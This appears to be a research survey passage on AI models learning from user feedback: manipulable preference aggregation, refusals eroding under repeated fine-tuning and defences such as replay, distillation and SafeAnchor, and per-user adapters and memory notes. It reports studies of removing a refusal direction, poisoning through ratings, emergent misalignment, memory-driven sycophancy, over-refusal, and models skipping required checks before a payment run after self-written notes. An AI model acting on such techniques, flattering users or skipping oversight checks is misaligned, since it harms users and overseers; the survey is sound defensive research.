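Users who want to influence the model may exaggerate their preferences. Suppose ten people each vote on a value for the length of answers, and the developer uses the mean. Nine want 0.50 and one wants 0.45. If everyone votes honestly, the mean is 0.495. By voting 0 instead, the tenth person can lower it to 0.45, the value they wanted. The median, which is the middle value when the votes are put in order, is 0.50 either way, so exaggerating gains nothing.

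A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest person can make the final model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, that person gains influence over the outcome by claiming to care strongly about a feature of the answers that nobody actually cares about.

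However, the paper proves that with $k$ people, any strategyproof method can give the group as little as $1/k$ of the benefit that the best model would. The proof uses the classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one fixed voter or only chooses between two fixed options. The first kind fails when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and the second fails when both options are bad.

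Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently, for instance their length without their tone. They estimate what each person wants, take the median for each feature, and allow for uncertainty by choosing the model with the best guaranteed result. This is approximately strategyproof. The shortfall from the best model is at most of the order of

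$$\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa\,k\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons each person gives, and $\kappa$ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the relevant answers. With 10 features, 1,000 people and $\kappa = 1$, the first part is 0.1. Bringing the second part down to 0.1 as well would take a billion comparisons from each person. The true requirement may be far lower, but the guarantee is of no use when most people give one correction.

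The definition also covers only one person misreporting alone. Medians resist a few extreme votes, but they can shift sharply when a group is nearly evenly split. If 51 people want 0 and 50 want 1, the median is 0, and one person switching from 0 to 1 moves it to 1, while the mean moves by only about 0.01.

### When the filter removes the wrong people

Minorities and experts also disagree with most users, and a filter based on disagreement can't easily separate them from trolls. Suppose 950 of 1,000 users like an answer that repeats a popular misconception, while 50 specialists reject it. A model trained on all the ratings predicts approval. If the specialists disagree with its predictions often enough, the filter discards their ratings, and the next model is trained on even less evidence against the misconception. Using the median rating wouldn't help either, because the median would still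 be approval.

When half the users were trolls in Ju and colleagues' test, only 54% of the labels that their best filter removed were actually bad. When all the users were honest, the same filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%. That increase is a minor drawback if trolls are common, but filtering BlenderBot's real data produced a gain of only 1.3 points. Xu and colleagues measured this gain only on answers that three reviewers agreed on, so their test left out most of the cases in which a minority might reasonably have disagreed.

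Shi and colleagues partly avoid the problem by assuming a single ideal set of preferences, measuring every source against it and counting any difference as error. They contrast this with work that treats people's differing preferences as equally valid. Under their definition, someone who wants more formal answers than most people do is an imperfect source.

Limits per person are fairer to minorities because they don't depend on what anyone says. If 10% of users want formal answers, they keep 10% of the weight. But the same limit gives a specialist with 200 valid corrections only one vote, so the developer needs another way to use that person's work. For facts, a reviewer can check the corrections against a reliable source and accept all 200 if they are right. This would also catch a false claim on a subject that nobody else has corrected, which neither a limit nor a filter does reliably.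 Reviewers can't check matters of taste this way, and a user who keeps asking for formal answers may be accurately reporting what they want.

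## Loss of safety behaviour under repeated fine-tuning

Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, so checking each correction for false or harmful content doesn't guarantee that the model stays safe. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with harmful activities such as malware and fraud. That behaviour can fade while a model learns something unrelated, just as Kongsilp's model lost telecom skills while learning airline bookings.

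### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave an early demonstration of this loss in two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained the OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, which trains and hosts a model using examples the customer uploads. The examples came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after one pass over the data, the researchers sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst rating.

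| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

In every case, safety declined more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects, so an average across subjects can understate the largest declines. Larger update steps and smaller batches generally reduced safety more. Additional passes over the data didn't necessarily reduce it further, perhaps because an overfitted model also gives worse answers to harmful requests.

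Qi and colleagues also added examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data. With 500 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training on Alpaca was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. With 1,000 examples, the rate was 22.1%.

OpenAI already screened customers' training data for harmful content in 2023, but screening can't prevent this damage when the data contains nothing harmful. The researchers therefore recommended also testing the finished model and withholding it if it fails.

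OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It notified developers on 7 May 2026, and the next day it updated *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) to say that the platform no longer accepted new users. According to a company email quoted by a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base model.

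The risk exists even without such a service, because anyone can fine-tune a model with downloadable weights, and a developer who trains a shared model on corrections fine-tunes it repeatedly. If a developer releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor does, testing each finished model requires almost five rounds of safety tests a day.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns to continue almost anything, including harmful material. It learns to refuse afterwards, from a much smaller amount of training. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a study by Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning moved models back toward their earlier behaviour, with a stronger effect in larger models.

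Refusals also seem to rest on few internal features. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) summarises research by Arditi and colleagues, who found that refusal in 13 open models depended mostly on one direction in each model's activations. When they removed it, the models refused almost nothing. Later studies found several directions, so the number is in dispute. Guo and colleagues looked at adapter weights instead and found that about eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the variation in the gradients on safety examples.

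This concentration can't explain the loss by itself. One of those adapters has 131,072 weights, so an update in a random direction would have only about 0.006% of its squared length in the eight safety directions. Ordinary tasks can do much damage only if their updates point partly along those eight directions.

One explanation for this overlap is how answers begin. According to later work by Qi and others, safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. A model that has begun with "I can't help" usually goes on to refuse, while one that has begun with "Here is" usually goes on to comply. Nearly all ordinary training examples, whatever their subject, begin by answering.

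Suppose a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time when a request is harmful and 0.1% of the time when it is harmless. If training lowers the log-odds of that opening, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 3 for every request, the refusal rate for harmless requests falls from 0.1% to 0.005%, which no user would notice. The rate for harmful requests falls from 95% to 49%.

The training loss wouldn't show this either, because ordinary task data contains no harmful requests. The model can stop refusing them without making any more errors on its training examples.

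### Is it forgetting, or learning to comply?

One explanation for the loss of safety is forgetting as defined earlier, in which new material overwrites old. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the training material has to be new for safety to decline. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, once with the supplied answers and once with the model's own answers. They measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled.

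The model became much more harmful when trained on the supplied answers, but ended only slightly worse than before when trained on its own, and had improved after one pass over Dolly in that condition. Since the training procedure was the same, the content or style of the supplied answers must have caused most of the damage.

This doesn't show that the damage comes from new knowledge. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of answering question $x$ with $y$, then

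$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

At the start of training, the gradients on a model's own randomly sampled answers therefore cancel on average. The supplied answers came from elsewhere, so they can push the model in a consistent direction, and either an unfamiliar style or an unfamiliar fact could cause this. (On-policy training, discussed two sections below, uses this property.) It is also unclear whether the models were instruction-tuned before the experiment. Fraser and colleagues say they were, but link to versions without that training, which would have had less safety behaviour to lose.

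Qi and colleagues suggested another possible cause, a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. Each example in Alpaca rewards an answer, so the model may learn to answer everything. But in the experiment by Fraser and colleagues, the model's own answers presumably complied with requests just as often, and training on them did little harm. So practice at answering probably isn't enough to cause the loss of safety behaviour. The examples also have to move the model away from what it would have said anyway.

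*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific version of this idea, arguing that the loss of safety behaviour depends on whether training reverses the model's own refusals. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and training on helpful answers to those requests teaches them to comply. If a model learns to refuse less in general, rather than only in these cases, it may also stop refusing harmful requests.

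In one set of experiments, three models trained on ordinary harmless instructions scored between 1.00 and 1.13 on a harm scale from 1 to 5, about the same as before training. When the data consisted of harmless requests that a model had tended to refuse, the scores rose to between 2.1 and 2.8, although automated screening found nothing harmful in that data. The more strongly a model initially tended to refuse the training requests, the more harmful it became.

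Reversed refusals can't be the whole explanation. The models in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study were trained to complete code and answer science questions, requests they probably refused rarely, if ever, and they still became much less safe. They also trained for longer, with 936 updates for each of three tasks. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 examples in most runs and measured the main results after 300 updates. Ordinary data may reduce safety more slowly than reversed refusals do.

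Reversed refusals are more worrying for a model that learns from its users, because people complain when a model refuses something harmless. Each complaint may be justified, but together they could form a training set much like the one in the experiment.

Training on a narrow fault can have even wider effects. In work that Fraser and colleagues summarise, Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly on many unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Unlike the loss of refusals after training on harmless data, it arises from training examples that are themselves bad, though only in one respect. Users could supply such examples, since Hillel and colleagues taught a model to write insecure code through ratings alone.

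### Three harmless tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned two open chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on three tasks, one after another. The tasks were completing program code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each had 5,000 examples, which the model went through three times. After each task, they merged the trained adapter into the weights and began the next task from there. Then they measured the attack success rate, which is the share of 240 harmful requests that the model complied with, as determined by an automated judge.

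The experiments covered all six orders of the three tasks. The starting rate was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama.

| Order of tasks | Mistral, after each task | Llama, after each task |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, questions | 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2% | 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6% | 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1% |
| Code, questions, summaries | 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8% | 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8% |
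| Summaries, questions, code | 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1% | 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6% |
| Questions, code, summaries | 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5% | 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9% |
| Questions, summaries, code | 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9% | 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6% |

Every training order left both models less safe than before. Attack success rose to an average of 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama, but the size of the increase varied widely with the order. After training on the same 15,000 examples, Llama ended at 19.6% with the best order and 52.1% with the worst.

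The gap is too wide to be due to chance. With 240 requests, the sampling error is about three percentage points. Repeating one of the orders with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama.

The timing of the science questions mattered most. Llama's rate right after them was 10.4% when they came first and averaged 47.7% when they came last. Part of this difference is due to the other two tasks, which had already raised the rate by then. In a fairer comparison, of models that had finished all three tasks, Llama averaged 23.8% with the science questions first, 29.2% with them second and 47.7% with them last. Mistral shows the same pattern, with about 60%, 70% and 75%.

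Training on code at the end of a sequence had the opposite effect, lowering the rate of harmful answers in all four cases. The drop may reflect lower-quality answers that the judge didn't count as harmful, rather than a return of refusals. Qi and colleagues suspected the same of their overfitted models. The final model looked safer than the version before it but was still less safe than the starting model.

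Attack success also rose when the models were trained on only one kind of task. After three successive batches of code, 5,000 examples in all, it was 17.5 percentage points higher for Mistral and 22.9 points higher for Llama. It rose less for a third model, Gemma-2-9B, from 2.1% to 8.5% on average over the six orders.

All this training came in long blocks, each on one subject. A live stream of corrections is usually more mixed. The study did not include a run that mixed the three tasks, so its results can't show how much mixing would reduce the damage.

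### An experiment in which order hardly mattered

Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Llama-2-7B-Chat and got a different result. They trained the model on medical questions, legal reasoning and code in all six orders, five times each. The model's safety score, on which higher is safer, fell from 91.4 to between 40.5 and 44.9, so the loss was severe and nearly the same in every order.

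Both teams used the same adapter width and peak learning rate, and trained for three passes over 5,000 examples per task. Their experiments therefore differ mainly in the safety measure, the tasks and the models.

The safety measure probably explains much of why order appeared to have little effect. The safety score averages three scores, for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and avoiding social bias, so it may hide an effect of order on refusals. If the other two scores stayed the same, a difference of 4.4 points in the average could reflect a difference of 13 points in refusals. Refusals can't account for the whole fall in the average, however. The three scores initially added up to 274.2, and refusals contributed at most 100 of this, so if only refusals had changed, the average would have stayed above 58 even if the model had stopped refusing altogether. The final averages were in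 the low forties, which means that truthfulness, bias or both also got much worse.

It is hard to check because the paper also uses 91.4 as the starting refusal rate to calculate the threshold for its safety monitor. Separate refusal rates for all six orders would settle much of the disagreement.

The choice of tasks may also affect how much order matters. In the main order, the score dropped by 13, 17 and 18 points, so each task did roughly similar damage. If tasks do about equal damage in any position, their order can't matter much. In the other study, the science questions raised Llama's attack success by 5 points when they came first and by 22 in one of the orders where they came last.

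There is weak evidence that the studies agree. The two orders that ended with medical questions had the lowest scores, 40.5 and 41.3, compared with 42.8 to 44.9 for the rest. Ending with questions also gave the worst result in the study by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. Guo and colleagues suggest that models end up slightly less safe when code comes last, but their figures for the six orders don't support this.

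They agree that the losses accumulate, which matters more for a model that keeps learning. When Guo and colleagues added finance and science as fourth and fifth tasks, the score fell further, to 32.7 and then 24.9.

Their remedy, SafeAnchor, protects safety much as AlphaEdit protects old facts, by removing from each update the part that lies along protected directions. It finds these directions from 500 safety examples, collects them in a matrix $V$ and replaces the task's gradient $g$ with

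$$\tilde g = g - VV^\top g$$

The method relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety, and recomputes the directions after each task. An additional penalty keeps the model's answers to safety-related requests close to those of the previous version. If refusals still drop by more than 5%, the model gets a short round of training on safety examples.

With SafeAnchor, the safety score after three tasks was 85.2, compared with 43.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, and performance on the tasks was only 1.3 points lower. Strict blocking alone gave 79.6, which supports the idea that the damage from ordinary tasks occurs along the safety directions. Mixing 10% safety data into each task gave 64.8. None of these tests measured over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones), which can also keep a model's safety score high.

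### Replay and distillation

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did measure over-refusal when they compared two ways of preserving safety. Both use a store of 500 examples, which the trainer mixes into each task. In the main tests, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests that sounded harmful, with helpful answers. The full loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X), Y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r\big)$$

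Here $f_\theta$ gives the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token. $X$ and $Y$ are the requests and target answers of the current task, while $X_r$ and $Y_r$ are the stored requests and target answers. $Z_r$ contains the starting model's logits on the stored examples. CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the target answer is probable, and MSE is the mean squared difference.

The $\beta$ term is supervised replay, which trains the model on the stored answers. The $\alpha$ term is distillation, which trains it to match the starting model's logits. Setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to 0 removes the corresponding term.

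Distillation and replay behave differently even on the same example. Suppose the starting model refused a stored request with probability 0.90, and task training has lowered this to 0.70. Both loss terms push the probability back up. Distillation stops at 0.90, where the logits again match the starting model's, and would pull the probability down if it went higher. Replay keeps pushing toward 1, because its loss, $-\log p$, reaches zero only there. This extra push can also make the model more likely to refuse other requests, including harmless ones.

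The table gives averages over three of the six orders. Over-refusal is the share of 500 difficult harmless requests that the model refused.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
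| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Replay made Mistral far safer than it had been at the start, but the model then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Distillation mostly kept each model's original behaviour, so Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones.

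Those harmless requests come from a test designed to be hard. The rise in Llama's over-refusal is clearer on an easier test, where the rate was 4.8% at the start, 24.9% with replay, 4.5% with distillation and 10.5% with both.

Training on the tasks alone made Llama more willing to answer in general. Its over-refusal fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, while attack success rose more than sixfold. People with innocent questions would have seen only the improvement, so complaints would probably have gone down.

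Scores on the three tasks don't show the trade-off either. On code, for instance, Mistral averaged between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method. The share of harmless examples in the store did affect over-refusal and attack success. The researchers raised this share from 30% to 50% in two orders with Mistral, with both methods in use. In one order, over-refusal fell by 11 points and attack success rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell by 15 points and attack success rose only from 6.7% to 7.9%.

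Using both methods also removed most of the effect of order. Across all six orders, Mistral's attack success ended between 6.2% and 8.8%, compared with 57.9% to 76.2% when it was trained on the tasks alone. For Llama, the range shrank from 32.5 points to 1.3. The ranges shrank partly because rates so close to zero have little room to vary. Over-refusal, which wasn't close to zero, still varied by about 12 points for Mistral and 10 for Llama.

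The experiments don't test whether 500 stored examples would be enough for hundreds of updates, or how well the models would keep refusing when people adapt their requests to get around the refusals. Automated judges produced all the figures.

### Distillation from a safer model

If distillation copies the starting model, it should work much better when that model is safe. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that it does in *Unforgotten Safety*, which treats the loss of safety as forgetting, with safety training as the old task and a customer's data as the new one. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless requests, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, on judging the sentiment of film reviews, or on code.

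Ordinary fine-tuning raised attack success to 66.0% after mathematics and 46.4% after code, but only to 6.2% after film reviews. With distillation on stored safety examples, attack success was between 0.5% and 0.7% in all three cases. Essentially the same method left Mistral at 46.7%. The most likely reason for the difference is the model that the method copies, though the tasks and tests also differed, and each model here learned only one new task.

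Distillation slightly reduced the share of mathematics problems solved, to 22.0% from 24.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time after training on mathematics with another method, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety.

Alssum and colleagues also made 10% of the customer's data harmful. Attack success then rose to 77–87% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 1.7–5.9% with distillation. The distilled models refused 9–16% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with about 1% for the models with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper doesn't give this refusal rate for the safe model before it learned the task, so distillation may have preserved these refusals or added to them.

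A variant that uses no stored examples, and instead matches the safe model's internal activations on the customer's own data, worked less reliably. When 10% of the data was harmful, it kept attack success on the mathematics task at 2.7%, with hardly any over-refusal. At 20%, attack success rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for distillation on stored examples. A developer who trains on public corrections rarely knows what share is harmful, so the stored examples are probably worth keeping.

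### Why the refusal direction was a poor guide

If one internal direction controls refusal, a developer might hope to monitor safety by checking that this direction stays the same. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this idea. They recorded activations in one layer while a model read harmful and harmless requests, and calculated the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

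They then measured the cosine similarity between $r$ before and after training, which is 1 if the direction hasn't changed. They also removed the direction from the trained model's activations and counted how many of its refusals disappeared.

| Training | Mistral: similarity | Mistral: attack success | Llama: similarity | Llama: attack success | Llama: refusals lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
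| Tasks only | 0.74 | 69.6% | 0.89 | 38.3% | 65% |
| With replay | 0.72 | 1.0% | 0.83 | 1.2% | 6% |
| With distillation | 0.98 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| With both | 0.96 | 7.1% | 0.99 | 1.4% | 54% |

How much the direction changed didn't predict safety. On both models, replay changed it most but gave a lower attack success rate than distillation, which changed it least.

Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation $x$ lies far enough along a direction $r$, so that $r \cdot x > b$. Training can then produce many more refusals by lowering the threshold $b$, without changing $r$. Something like this may have happened in Mistral, where distillation alone and both methods together left nearly the same direction but very different rates of compliance. Keeping the direction also preserves how the starting model used it, and the starting Mistral model already complied with half of the harmful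 requests.

In Llama, replay seems to have changed what refusals depend on. Removing the direction from the starting model eliminated 69% of its refusals, but removing it after replay eliminated only 6%. Refusals may now depend on another direction, on several at once or on a different layer. The tests covered only one layer per model and used 60 harmful requests, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

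A developer who monitored only this direction in Mistral would have found almost the same change after ordinary fine-tuning as after replay, even though one of those models complied with 70% of harmful requests and the other with 1%.

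## Learning that is kept to one user: adapters and memories

When all users share one set of weights, one person's corrections can weaken refusals or introduce a false claim for everyone else. A developer can prevent this by applying each person's corrections only to that person's assistant. The specialist with 200 valid corrections then gets their full benefit, and a troll's corrections affect only the answers the troll receives.

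But pooling corrections from many users also protects each user from mistakes and random error. One mistaken correction has a weight of 0.1% in a plain average of 1,000 corrections, but 20% if an assistant has received only five from its one user. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of corrections, so an estimate from five is about 14 times as noisy as one from 1,000.

Personal drift is also hard to notice, because the only person who sees the bad answers is the user whose corrections produced them, and that user may like them. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people used GPT-4o, and its flattery became obvious within days. Average scores can also hide personal drift. If one personal assistant in a thousand drifts so far that it fails every test, the average score over all assistants falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

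### An adapter trained on surprises

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, give each user a LoRA adapter and train it only on the interactions it has most to learn from. Each interaction gets the score

$$S = -\log\frac{p_{\text{adapter}}}{p_{\text{base}}} + \log p_{\text{base}}$$

where the two log-probabilities are averages per token of the user's text, with and without the adapter. The first term is high if the adapter hasn't yet learned to predict the text better than the base model does. The second lowers the score of gibberish, which the base model also finds improbable. Suppose the base model gives two texts an average log-probability of −2, and the adapter changes this to −1 for one and −2.5 for the other. Their scores are −3 and −1.5, so the second has priority. The system trains on the top 30% of each period's interactions.

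After training, the system scores the texts again and stores the 50 that the adapter still predicts worst by this measure. Kim and Kim call this store a replay buffer, but the system never trains on it again. When it answers, the system looks up similar texts in the buffer and averages its next-token probabilities with and without them in the prompt.

They tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on abstracts by 100 researchers and reviews by 100 Amazon customers. They scored the model's text with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with what each person actually wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the adapter and stored texts together, the score rose from 0.301 to 0.350 for abstracts and from 0.302 to 0.326 for reviews. With the adapter alone, the scores were 0.324 and 0.313, so the stored texts supplied about half of the gain.

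More training often made the adapter worse. On abstracts, training on every interaction scored 0.300, no better than having no adapter, while training on a random 30% of them scored 0.312. Another method repeatedly retrained on a user's whole history, and its score fell from 0.319 to 0.282 over four periods, below that of the untrained model. A personal adapter can therefore get worse without interference from other people.

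The method also needs a lot of data. Kim and Kim kept only researchers with more than 500 past publications and customers with more than 300 reviews. These were finished texts, which are more like a user's rewrite of an answer than a complaint about it, and few chatbot users would supply that many.

In another test, Kim and Kim replaced a user's data with a stranger's for two periods and then switched back. The score afterwards was 0.346, compared with 0.349 without the interruption. They take this as evidence of robustness, but it could also mean that the adapter mostly learns how abstracts are written in general. Fluent mistakes are a different danger, because they may look like the new preferences that the selection score picks out. Kim and Kim acknowledge that passing interests can be mistaken for lasting ones and that someone could poison the updates.

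### A direction computed from past feedback

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, leave the weights frozen and change the model's activations while it writes. For each past conversation $s$, they record the average activation $h$ in one layer during the first reply and during the last reply, after the user has asked for changes. They average the differences over all $S$ conversations and add the result to the activations $z$ during new replies:

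$$v = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(h_s^{\text{last}} - h_s^{\text{first}}\right), \qquad \tilde z = z + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. If someone keeps asking for missing steps in a derivation, $v$ should point toward answers that show them.

Forty simulated users each had 60 conversations with two Qwen3 models. An AI judge that knew each user's profile then compared answers on new topics. With the smaller model, steered answers had an Elo rating of 1605.2 and unsteered answers had 1364.0. With the larger model, the ratings were 1591.8 and 1341.9. These gaps imply that steered answers would beat unsteered ones about 80% of the time.

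Most of the gain seems to have come from changes that nearly all the simulated users would like. When Wang and colleagues used a direction computed from someone else's conversations, the rating was only 32 to 105 points lower than with the user's own, though they checked this for just five users.

The direction is a plain average, so the order of a given set of conversations doesn't affect it. For the same reason, it adapts slowly when the user's wishes change. Wishes that depend on the situation can cancel each other out. A user who wants short emails and detailed proofs may end up with a direction that barely shortens the emails or adds detail to the proofs.

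### Rules written in words

Tablan and colleagues tested a written memory shared across simulated bank customers, but a developer could give each user a separate one. The assistant writes its rules only after a conversation ends, so that a confident mistake partway through doesn't enter the memory.

Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Mistral Large succeeded only 6.4% of the time without memory, but corrections led to at least one success on 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved otherwise. Even when the store contains a correct rule, the assistant may not find or follow it. In the runs with corrections, Mistral repeated a success on its next attempt at the same task only 65% of the time.

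The rules that Sonnet had collected also helped another model, Mistral, whose success rate rose to 28.9%. A user who switches models may therefore not have to teach the new one from the beginning, but switching also won't remove a bad rule.

| Where the lesson is kept | Can a person read it? | Effect of order | Removing one lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | No | Each update starts from the previous weights | Retrain the adapter without it |
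| Direction | No | None for a fixed set of conversations | Recompute the average |
| Written notes | Yes | Depends on overwriting, retrieval and position in the prompt | Delete the note and any notes based on it |

### Order inside a memory

If a new note replaces an old one on the same subject, the memory behaves like the one-number model with a step size of 1, and only the latest correction counts. If the system keeps both notes, the answer depends on which one it retrieves. Tablan and colleagues do not let later notes contradict or weaken a verified rule, and they use a special procedure to merge rules that prescribe different actions in nearly identical situations. This favours early lessons, which was safe in their experiment because every correction was right. With real users, it could preserve an early mistake.

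Retrieval creates its own order effects. A system that retrieves the newest notes favours recent corrections, as a constant step size does. Retrieval by similarity avoids this, but similar notes aren't always relevant. In Kim and Kim's experiment, adding similar past reviews to the prompt of an untrained model lowered its score from 0.302 to 0.276. Their system ignores stored texts below a similarity threshold, and on reviews it used stored texts for only 41% of requests.

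Even when the same items reach the prompt, their order matters. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave small language models a list of sentences, each labelled with an invented word, and asked for the label of a new sentence. Reordering the examples did not change the average preference for the right label, but on half of the prompts it shifted the preference by more than one nat, changing the odds by a factor of more than 2.7. In one set of prompts, the average preference was 0.68 nats, equivalent to choosing the right label 66% of the time. A shift of one nat toward the wrong label would reduce that to 42%.

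Gao and Gao traced the effect to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. One group retrieves the labels and gives more weight to the most recent ones. The other makes the last label seen less likely to be chosen, and without it the model tends to choose that label. The two effects roughly cancel out on average, but not on every individual prompt. The size of the effect may be different for a list of personal notes than for a list of labelled sentences. Still, a developer who checks only average results could miss cases where re-sorting someone's notes reverses an answer.

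### When the assistant knows its user

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that current chatbots commonly keep notes about a user as text and insert them into the prompt of every new conversation. They gave 18 models such notes and found a median failure rate of 97% on questions where the notes could lead the model to agree with the user's beliefs. They had searched for questions that made models fail, so the 97% figure does not estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

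In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations from 38 students, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks. They then asked five models about personal conflicts in which an online community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong.

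| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with the conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the five models, a short profile drawn from the conversations had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the facts about the user. Conversations with no personal content also made Llama and Gemini more agreeable, by 15 and 9 points. GPT 5.1's results show that the increase isn't inevitable.

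What a system leaves out of its notes can also affect its answers. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated users who voiced a misconception in one conversation and asked a related question later. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time with notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. Mem0 mostly stored what the user had said and dropped the assistant's objections. The result was almost the same whether the assistant had supported or criticised the user.

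When the user admitted the mistake, however, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Replacing the notes with a summary of both sides lowered it from 41.0% to 12.8% without reducing the model's recall of facts. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, at 3.5% with Mem0 compared with 1.1% with the whole conversation. Notes may have less influence where a question has a definite answer that the model has already learned.

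Long conversations can also change a model's positions without any memory system. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases, and the action it chose in a related task shifted in 40.6%. Reading alone can also have this effect. Grok 4's stated position shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read long political texts. In a test of persuasion, stated positions shifted early, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew. Asking a model for its opinion after a few rounds could therefore miss later changes in its actions.

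### Do frozen weights make drift harmless?

If the weights are frozen, removing all the notes and earlier conversations is guaranteed to restore the reference model, with nothing forgotten. Switching off an adapter or steering direction restores it just as completely. But drift, as defined earlier, is a change in behaviour, and notes in the prompt can change behaviour a lot without changing the weights.

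*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect of a saved note can be, even when the request behind it was harmless. Users asked a model to stop seeking confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The model wrote itself a note, which the researchers loaded into new sessions with much higher stakes, including a $1.2 million payment run. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With the notes, they did so between 35% and 81% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

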